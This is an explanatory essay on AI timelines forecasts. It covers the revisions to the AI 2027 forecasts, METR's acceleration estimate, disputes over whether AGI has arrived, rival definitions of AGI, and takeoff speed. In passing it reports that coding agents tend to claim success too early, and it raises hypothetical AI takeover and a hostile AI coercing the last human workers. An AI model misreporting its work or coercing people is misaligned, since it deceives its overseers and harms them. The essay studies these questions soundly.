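(The group counts a bare year as the middle of that year, which is where the half-years come from.)

Only about two and a half of the seven years came from a change in Kokotajlo's median. Another year was the gap between his mode and his median in April 2025. The remaining three and a half came from switching to a later milestone, superintelligence, and to a model with someone else's settings.

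The change also mostly predated the December model. Kokotajlo wrote in November that his timelines were "a bit longer still", but The Independent presented the remark as an explanation of that model. His median was already 2030 when he wrote it, and by January it had moved only about five months later. Lifland's median moved slightly earlier, from 2035 in November to January 2035.

The reporters' mistake was partly excusable. The Guardian did tell its readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had later dates. At the start of its own announcement, the group said that the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, and further down it called this a shift in "our median". In January, the group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A journalist who had read only the scenario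 and the model's website would have struggled to make the right comparison.

Most of the five-year change in the coding model's forecast came from revisions to the model and its inputs, not from disappointing news about AI. The forecasters attribute about one year to new estimates of the model's parameters, mainly those for how fast AI was learning to handle longer tasks. About two more years came from expecting less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. The old model had left out how research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and a bug had exaggerated AI's help. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, and so did allowing for the computing power that experiments need. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, so his opinion changed less than its output did. One version of it gave December 2028 when his own median was 2030.

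A reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked whether the group had contacted the press. The group had written to every publication. Only one had replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistakes.

Kokotajlo's forecast at that time, which Ord describes in his essay for Forethought, was far less definite than any of the headlines. The most likely year for AI to match top experts was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Inc had summed up Kokotajlo's superintelligence forecast as 2034, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195, as a reader of Ord's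 essay pointed out.

### Later, then earlier again

Within weeks of the correction, the group was moving its dates the other way. The table gives the main forecasts since April 2025, with the statistic for each. A dash means the group's posts give no separate figure.

| Stated | Milestone | Statistic | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | median | 2028 | 2030 |
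| April 2025 | AGI | mode | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | median | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | median | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | mode | 2028 | – |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | median | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | median | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
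| August 2026 | Automated Coder | median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | 80% interval | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | median | end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | most probable outcome | in 2027 | in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | chance before 2028 | 35–65% | 35–65% |

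In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland did change their minds about when one milestone, the Automated Coder, would arrive. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they explain that AI was learning to handle longer programming tasks faster than they had assumed. They had thought the length of the tasks it could manage was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo's date also moved because he now thought an Automated Coder required less ability. He had thought it would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he decided that one year would probably be enough.

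By August the forecasters had a second way of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive, set out in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders at AGI companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain instead doubles every three and a half months, as the corrected staff surveys suggested, the date is November 2027, half a year earlier.

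Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved seven or eight months earlier between April and August. It's hard to say how much of this was a change of mind, because in August the group also settled on forecasts that assume no political delay. A forecaster who had previously allowed for delay would have had to move his date earlier even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

Kokotajlo's November forecast was a bigger change than it looks from the years alone, because it was for a harder milestone. In August his median for an Automated Coder was November 2027. In November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, though he had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved further, since in August his median even for automated coding, the easier milestone, was 2030. The change of milestone in November could easily have hidden a large change of view, whereas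 in January changes of milestone and statistic had made a modest one look large.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a ratio scale gives roughly that figure, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.)

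This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. On this measure, events were also about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In April the group had thought events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%.

They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. If AI's judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at the recent rate, the date is July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI performs gives late 2027. The speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff give mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model in which AI was already multiplying the pace by 1.7, the median was February 2027. All six authors concluded that the milestone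 would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately made development much slower.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports, and Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The authors also wrote quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been so wrong in August. The February 2027 date deserves little trust, since it comes from that same model after the authors discarded the runs that didn't match.

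The two ends of METR's range would lead to quite different forecasts. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI again accounts for 80% of it, AI is multiplying the pace by only about 1.2. One of the group's calculations assumes that AI was already doing that in May 2026. At the top of the range, AI would be multiplying the pace by about 2.4. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

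METR's figure also describes progress only on well-specified tasks at one company, while the group forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to choose good research questions as well, and those are seldom well specified. Tadepalli's doubts concern an even longer step, from excellence at AI research to excellence at everything else. Lifland and his co-authors allow for some of this. They think the researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but they put the chance of AI that dominates experts in every field before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Reporting only that they "expect AGI in 2027" omits the difference between these two forecasts.

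Still, the group's views had changed considerably. In April 2025, when the group published its story about 2027, its leader's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By November 2026, everyone who wrote the update thought that the event that sets off the story's intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027.

### Should the title have named a year?

Some readers have argued that the authors invited the misunderstanding. One commenter on Ord's essay wrote that, with medians of 2028 and 2031, the natural choice was a story about 2029 or 2030, and that choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous". He worried that once 2027 had passed, people would dismiss the authors and miss their point. A critic on LessWrong thought the title would attract attention in the short term but damage the authors' credibility in 2027. Ord shares the concern about 2027 because many people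 have heard of the scenario and many outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

One of Kokotajlo's co-authors replied that setting a story in the most likely year is fine as long as it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and he thought one person's view was better than a compromise between several. He said they had not explicitly considered the power of an early date to attract readers. Another reader defended the early date as a warning, arguing that it can be prudent to say something dangerous may well happen much sooner than people expect, even if it will probably happen later.

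These are good reasons for writing about 2027, but they don't fully answer the complaint about the title. The authors were open in the footnotes, but many more people saw the title, which had no room for a probability. The following year's headlines show how people understood it. Kokotajlo's remark to the New York Times also makes it harder to blame only the press.

A later year in the title would have helped less than the critics suggest. *AI 2030* would have been closer to the authors' medians, but reporters would presumably have treated it as a prediction too. Leaving out the year would have worked better. The group chose the title with a survey, in which Kokotajlo's third choice was *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. He now thinks it was the only one of his three favourites that would have been an improvement, though someone objected that the scenario contains only about seven paragraphs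 on what superintelligence looks like. When a reader urged him to rename the scenario, he was reluctant because doing so seemed to have large drawbacks and would only repeat something the group had said from the beginning.

The group's next big publication, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It proposes slowing AI development so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The year is a goal, and the group's forecasts were moving earlier at the time. Someone who had seen only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the group had postponed its prediction by thirteen years.

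Another reader thought the title hardly mattered. If AI has plainly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, he argued, nobody will hold the date against the authors, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have saved their reputation. He may be right about that, but an uneventful 2027 should count much more against their later forecast than their earlier one. In April 2025 they thought the story's events would probably take longer, so a quiet year would be only weak evidence against that forecast. In November 2026 they said a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work down, the later forecast will have failed.

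## The dispute over whether AGI already exists

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Other people had been saying for a year and a half that it already existed. If the second group is right, there is no wait for AGI left to call short or long.

### Claims of arrival

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model it had trained to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". He didn't define AGI, but suggested that it might be like pornography, in that he knows it when he sees it. He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He soon defended his claim in a second post, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?*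 (2025), writing that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. But he admitted that quite simple questions could trick it, and he didn't mind if people refused to call it AGI.

Researchers could test whether o3 beat most people on most topics, but not whether it deserved to be called AGI, and Cowen had stopped insisting on the label within a day or so. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, took a middle position in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI", meaning that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable elsewhere that people often need an expert to tell them which areas those are.

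Around the turn of 2026, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, made a similar claim about coding agents, which are AI models that operate a computer by typing commands. In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, he writes that they meet "some definitions" of AGI and calls them "infant AGI". As evidence, he lists what he had done with them in a month, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They had handled his invoices, gathered all the proposed state legislation on AI, replicated three machine-learning papers and built a model to predict American corn yields.

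Ball also said that Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra reported this claim in a January 2026 post and disagreed, because Opus 4.5 still couldn't do some useful cognitive tasks, such as running a vending machine at a profit. AI agents were also still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which she thinks is why they did badly on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at one-off tasks. Ball's own account supports her. The agents' help was impressive but not "highly autonomous", since he chose the projects, made the agents write plans before they started, and warned that they tend to claim success too early.

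Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, made a more systematic case in Nature in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they take general intelligence to mean strong performance in many domains. They don't require perfection, because no person knows everything. Nor do they require a body, because Stephen Hawking could think with almost no use of his body. They weigh evidence in three tiers, much as people do when they judge one another. A system reaches the first tier by holding an adequate conversation, and the second with olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. They conclude that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough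 to count as general intelligence.

The four academics are right that critics often hold machines to a standard no individual meets. But comparing AI with an individual leaves out people's ability to fill their gaps by learning. Someone who has never run a vending machine can learn to do it in a few weeks. The academics count "instant learning" among the excessive demands made of AI, but Cotra asks only for ordinary learning.

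In the same month, the LessWrong post *AGI is Here* (2026) proposed a lower bar, "minimum viable AGI". A system would qualify if it could think, plan, pursue goals and "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can. The writer thought that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 qualified, even though there were tasks they couldn't do, such as making a peanut butter sandwich. One reader replied that "general" is meant to contrast with "narrow", so an AI is disqualified if there is a single computer task that a typical person can do and it can't.

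### "The AGI era"

The most prominent claim came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered any contract terms, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

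Brockman did point to evidence from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Earlier in the year, the blogger ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* had reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

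The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between the two scores as a reason for doubt. I think the gap is a better reason to ask what "the system" includes, which hardly any definition of AGI specifies. Even the lower score is far higher than those of previous models. Still, ARC Prize, which built the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

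Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was measuring Astra against all human cognitive abilities. Brockman could agree that such tasks exist and still feel that the AGI era had begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

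People who have thought about AGI for much longer also disagree. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models. He considers them general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things for which nobody had specifically trained them. They were barely articulate, but he treats how well a model does those things as a separate matter. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks today's models don't qualify because he expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than people do after reading far less. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, finds that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, though faster. The second objection shows only that Astra doesn't exceed Goertzel's abilities, which a human-level system wouldn't have to do.

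### Five definitions

Some of these people were working from published definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the newest. Its co-authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, so people with very different expectations of AI can at least agree on what AGI means. The table compares this definition with four other often-quoted ones.

| Definition | Which tasks | What standard | Capability or use |
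|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | most work of economic value | better than humans | partly use, since much work can't be tried out in a laboratory |
| OpenAI elsewhere: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | not stated | smarter than humans, without saying which | capability |
| Google DeepMind's levels of AGI | a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | graded, from an unskilled human to superhuman | capability |
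| François Chollet: a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | tasks unlike those in training | how efficiently it learns, with no pass mark | capability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | the range of cognitive tasks such an adult can do | at least as good as that adult | capability |

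DeepMind's scale has six levels: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". Its researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" in 2023. Someone who uses the scale can therefore say, without contradiction, that AGI of a sort has existed for years and that the expert level is still to come. But DeepMind's paper doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must manage before it counts as general, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains.

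Chollet's definition is about learning, while the other four are mostly about what a system can already do. A model that had memorised every profession's textbooks might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and fail Chollet's, and a quick learner that knew almost nothing would do the reverse. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence by Chollet's standard, because the test measures how efficiently a system learns new games, but it is only indirect evidence of the ability to do paid work.

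Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter also contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A country could therefore bring AGI closer or push it further away under this definition by changing how much it pays for care work.

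### Why the dates came apart

The differences between definitions of AGI once seemed unimportant. In a 2026 essay, Toner explains that if AI had progressed smoothly, like a child going from preschool to a doctorate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities have been very uneven. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI can operate a computer. Scores on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, but few people would have expected AI to score higher on the mathematics.

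An invented example shows how much this unevenness matters. Suppose AI reaches human level on a hundred tasks at a steady rate between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026. It masters half of them by the start of 2025 and the rest a year later. If one person's definition of AGI requires half the tasks and another's requires all of them, their dates for AGI will be one year apart. Now suppose the same progress is spread evenly from the start of 2013 to the start of 2037. AI still masters half the tasks by the start of 2025, but it takes another twelve years to master the rest. At the end of 2026, the two people can agree about every one of the hundred tasks while one says AGI arrived two years ago and the other says it is ten years away.

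Real dates are spread even more widely.

| Who | What they count as arrival | Date | Years from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | a model that people can ask to do open-ended things | by 2023 | –3 or earlier |
| Cowen | knows it when he sees it | April 2025 | –1.7 |
| Chen and co-authors | broad competence of the kind individual humans have | by February 2026 | –0.8 |
| Brockman | no definition given | about September 2026 | –0.3 |
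| AI Futures Project | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about even odds by the end of 2027 | 1 |
| Erdil | full automation | 2040 (median) | 14 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | about 2057 (estimated median) | 30 |

Chen and his co-authors don't claim that AI outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, and the institute's experts weren't asked whether a chatbot is as versatile as one ordinary person, so they could all be right. Marcus has stated what would change his mind. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence that a system is general. If Huang and Marcus both forecast those ten tasks, they would find out whether they disagree about AI or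 only about what counts as AGI.

### Naming the milestone

Toner would stop using "AGI" altogether. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when all existing AI was far from meeting any definition of it, but AI now meets some people's definitions and not others'. She thinks the term had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general but mostly not at human level. She imagines a discussion of AGI in which one person means o3 with its tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third means a conscious artificial human brain.

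She recommends naming the event that is supposed to change everything and explaining why it would. The event might be the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, AI that no longer needs people, or AI that deserves moral consideration. Some of these are much clearer than others. "As adaptable as a human" raises most of the same questions as "AGI", and there is no agreed test for moral status. Even the automation of AI research can be misunderstood. Cotra and Erdil meant different things by it in 2023, though they cleared up the confusion in the same conversation, which rarely happens in arguments about AGI.

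Toner suggests the term "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. The term is also vague, but she thinks it is still far enough from present AI to be useful. One of her readers had already seen misleading definitions of superintelligence and doubted that this would last. Events in November 2026 make the doubt look reasonable. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, set off talk of a "Singularity", a point beyond which machines rather than people drive progress. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that the Singularity is not here yet but "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

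Replacing AGI with another broad term doesn't help much. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject AGI on the grounds that humans are not general either. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do". Speed of learning is easier to measure than ability at everything, but people will disagree about what is important just as they disagree about what is economically valuable.

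### AI that could survive without us

Cotra proposes a much more concrete milestone in her January 2026 post, a self-sufficient AI population. She defines this as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The AI would have to repair its buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and eventually invent new technology as resources ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this "absolutely crazy", and she sees that as a reason to use the milestone, because it reveals a disagreement that is hard to see when people talk about AGI.

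In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the same milestone less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Yet by Cotra's account, he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. If the two had discussed AGI in a purely cognitive sense, they might have thought they more or less agreed.

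Lee's doubts are about the physical world. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. Humanoid robots are much harder to build because they need hands as sensitive as ours and have to work for years without expensive repairs. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable machines. He also wonders how AI would acquire knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

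Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI would make the existing machines far more useful. Chip factories can't keep up with demand, which gives companies a strong reason to train AI on their workers' unwritten knowledge, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out much of the rest by experiment. It might also design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology instead of using humanoid robots. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

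Lee's examples show that robots spread slowly when profits are thin and human labour is cheap, but they are weaker evidence about chip factories, where profits are large. His point about remote and unusual jobs is harder to answer. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the 1% of the work that a machine can't, and there are many such places. Cotra's reply depends on robots becoming general enough to handle surprises, which hasn't happened yet.

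The two also discussed a weaker milestone, in which AI directs everything and people do only the remaining physical work. Lee expects this to be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra finds a few thousand plausible. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions, and she would like someone to work out the real number and track it every year. Tracking it would help with the main practical problem of the self-sufficiency milestone, that nobody can test what would happen if everyone died. It would also give earlier warning, because a hostile AI wouldn't need full self-sufficiency if it could bribe or coerce the last few thousand workers.

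Lee and Cotra agreed on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Both would watch the number, cost and abilities of humanoid robots over the next few years. Lee would take a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were clumsy. Cotra would expect later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Their dispute is substantive by Chalmers's test because they can conduct it without the word AGI.

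### In defence of vagueness

Ord thinks AGI can be a useful concept even though it is vague. In his essay for Forethought, he imagines hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. They talk about being inside the cloud and above it, and plan for both, bringing rope for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. The mist thickens gradually, so they can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but it was still sensible to bring the rope. Ord compares AGI to the cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. He thinks things are already "getting a bit misty", though he would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the academics in Nature did.

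Ord and Toner disagree less than it first appears, since both say that fuzzy concepts can be useful from far away but become much less useful close up. For his own forecast, Ord names a more specific threshold, such as AI that could take over the world if it were hostile, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. He treats these as roughly equivalent, but Lee's doubts about robots suggest that they could be reached many years apart.

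The comparison with hikers also leaves out how uneven AI's abilities are. A hiker is at one altitude at a time, so everyone in the party agrees that they will pass through the mist, then the cloud, then the clear air, and that they will need the rope before the cameras. AI can be far above the cloud in mathematics and still below it in running a small shop, so people preparing for AI can't assume that its dangers and benefits will come in a fixed order.

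### "AGI is not a milestone"

In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, went further than Toner and argued that no definition would turn AGI into a milestone. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion and its effects on the war were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, they argue, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

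Narayanan and Kapoor found a flaw in each kind of definition. Some, like the one in OpenAI's charter, depend on AI's effects in the world. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it experiment on patients, so nobody can settle the question by testing a model in isolation. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe understanding. Definitions based on test scores, such as those on Metaculus, encourage companies to build systems that pass the tests without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor said it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI, but thought this revealed more about the term than about o3. Cowen barely disagreed with them about what o3's release would change. He had said that AGI was not much of a social event and that he didn't expect share prices to move.

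Events since then mostly support them. People have announced AGI at least four more times, and none of the announcements was a turning point. But those people used undemanding definitions of AGI or none at all. A self-sufficient AI population would matter a great deal, even if no one noticed the exact day it arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that self-sufficiency depends on how much power people give to AI as well as its capability. They believe that people can keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good reasons to do so. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to. They disagree about what companies will do, and would still disagree if everyone stopped talking about AGI.

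They make one important exception, for AI that improves itself without limit. They doubt this will happen, but they concede that they could be wrong and call for early warning systems in case it starts to. They write that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide the warning, because AGI could arrive long before such self-improvement or long after it. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the kind of measurement they had in mind, and METR made it without having to decide whether AGI existed.

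## Near dates for AGI, distant dates for a changed world

Tyler Cowen, who thinks AGI arrived in April 2025, expects AI to raise economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. In a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he says people themselves will be the bottleneck. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 28 years at 2.5%. A decade at the faster rate would leave it about 5% larger than a decade at the slower one. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI to change the economy much more than Cowen does, even though Cowen thinks AGI is already here.

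In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that a decade ago, people arguing about whether AI might end humanity often argued about whether AGI was a century away or only twenty years. Now even people who doubt the danger have timelines of "ten years or five years or negative two months". She suspects that many of them combine a very early date for AGI with a very late date for AI transforming the physical world. If so, they still disagree with her about timelines, but to that transformation rather than to AGI. She offers this as an impression and cites no survey.

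### Years of progress per year

Takeoff speed usually means the time from AGI to superintelligence, a definition Cotra takes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. She finds both "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery, and thinks it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming things it can do. She therefore measures takeoff by its effects outside the computer.

Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology over the last twenty years, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would make in each calendar year after that.

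On the "fast takeoff" view, AI that automates AI research improves itself and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, but the AI then needs only days, weeks or months to create things that would have taken people centuries to invent.

On the "slow takeoff" view, AI also improves itself faster and faster, but only once it has automated the physical industries it depends on as well. That takes longer, and people would see signs of it in the physical world before AI could fully replace scientists. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

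Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried expect no takeoff. They think automated research would speed up technology modestly, or just keep it from stagnating.

The paces in this table are invented, to show how far the three views diverge from the same starting date.

| View | Years of progress made in 2029, 2030 and 2031 | Technology at the end of 2031 is what people alone would have had in |
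|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1¼, 1¼, 1¼ | late 2032 |
| Slow takeoff | 3, 15, 60 | about 2107 |
| Fast takeoff | 300 in 2029 alone | after 2329 |

The forecasters in all three rows expect AGI in 2028, but their advice would be very different. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI gives a country weapons that are centuries ahead, it can probably impose its will on everyone else. Slowing AI down would also be worthwhile if it gave people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrived. In the top row, there is little reason to seek or fear a six-month lead, or to slow AI down.

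Cotra's own expectations are far from the top row. In a February 2026 interview, Wiblin's *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, she gives "a pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She calls this 10,000 years of progress instead of 25. On her own yardstick the number would be smaller, because technology advanced far more slowly for most of the last 10,000 years than it does now. If most of the change since the hunter-gatherers came in the last few centuries, a few hundred years at the recent pace would match it. Even 300 years of progress by 2050 would mean about thirteen years of progress per calendar year.

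Other people measure takeoff by economic growth, which can reverse the labels. In a 2025 Epoch podcast, Barnett and Erdil discussed when growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* calls Barnett's median of 10 to 15 years "short timelines" and Erdil's 30 to 35 years or more "long". Cowen's forecast of 2.5% never reaches the threshold, so by this measure his timeline is longer than Erdil's.

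Cotra qualifies her explanation slightly by noting that people who expect AGI very soon, such as within one or two years, are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it. They appear to expect a very long takeoff, but part of that time is the wait for AI to reach what others would call AGI. Her question about 2028 avoids this problem because it specifies what the AI can do.

### The point of no return

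In the 2021 discussion about the words "short" and "long", Kokotajlo measured timelines to a point of no return, while one of his readers measured them to a world transformed by AI. The reader predicted that the next ten or twenty years of AI would resemble the rise of the internet companies. Those companies had replaced General Motors and Ford among the most valuable in the world, and since 2004 a fund of technology shares had gained 734%, against 294% for the S&P 500. Yet economic growth over the same two decades had been the slowest in more than a century. The reader likewise expected AI to be everywhere and make some companies rich, while people still worked for pay. He thought impressive demonstrations concealed difficulties in automating labour. For instance, software could transcribe about three quarters of a conversation, but it struggled to tell who was speaking or to spell a made-up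 name like "Glueberry".

Kokotajlo replied that he expected the same of the 2030s, and that growth would not accelerate "until it's already too late", so they seemed to agree on that much.

Kokotajlo used "point of no return" to mean a period in which the value of anything people can do about AI falls steeply, so they should plan to finish that work by then. Examples would include an AI takeover, persuasion tools that wreck public reasoning, or AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easy to develop.

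The reader didn't think there was a single moment after which effort is wasted. He compared acting early to having money early: sooner is generally better, but the advantage changes gradually. The best action also depends on how far off the change is. If he had known about the problem in the 1920s, he might have recommended investing in the stock market until it was clearer what form AI would take.

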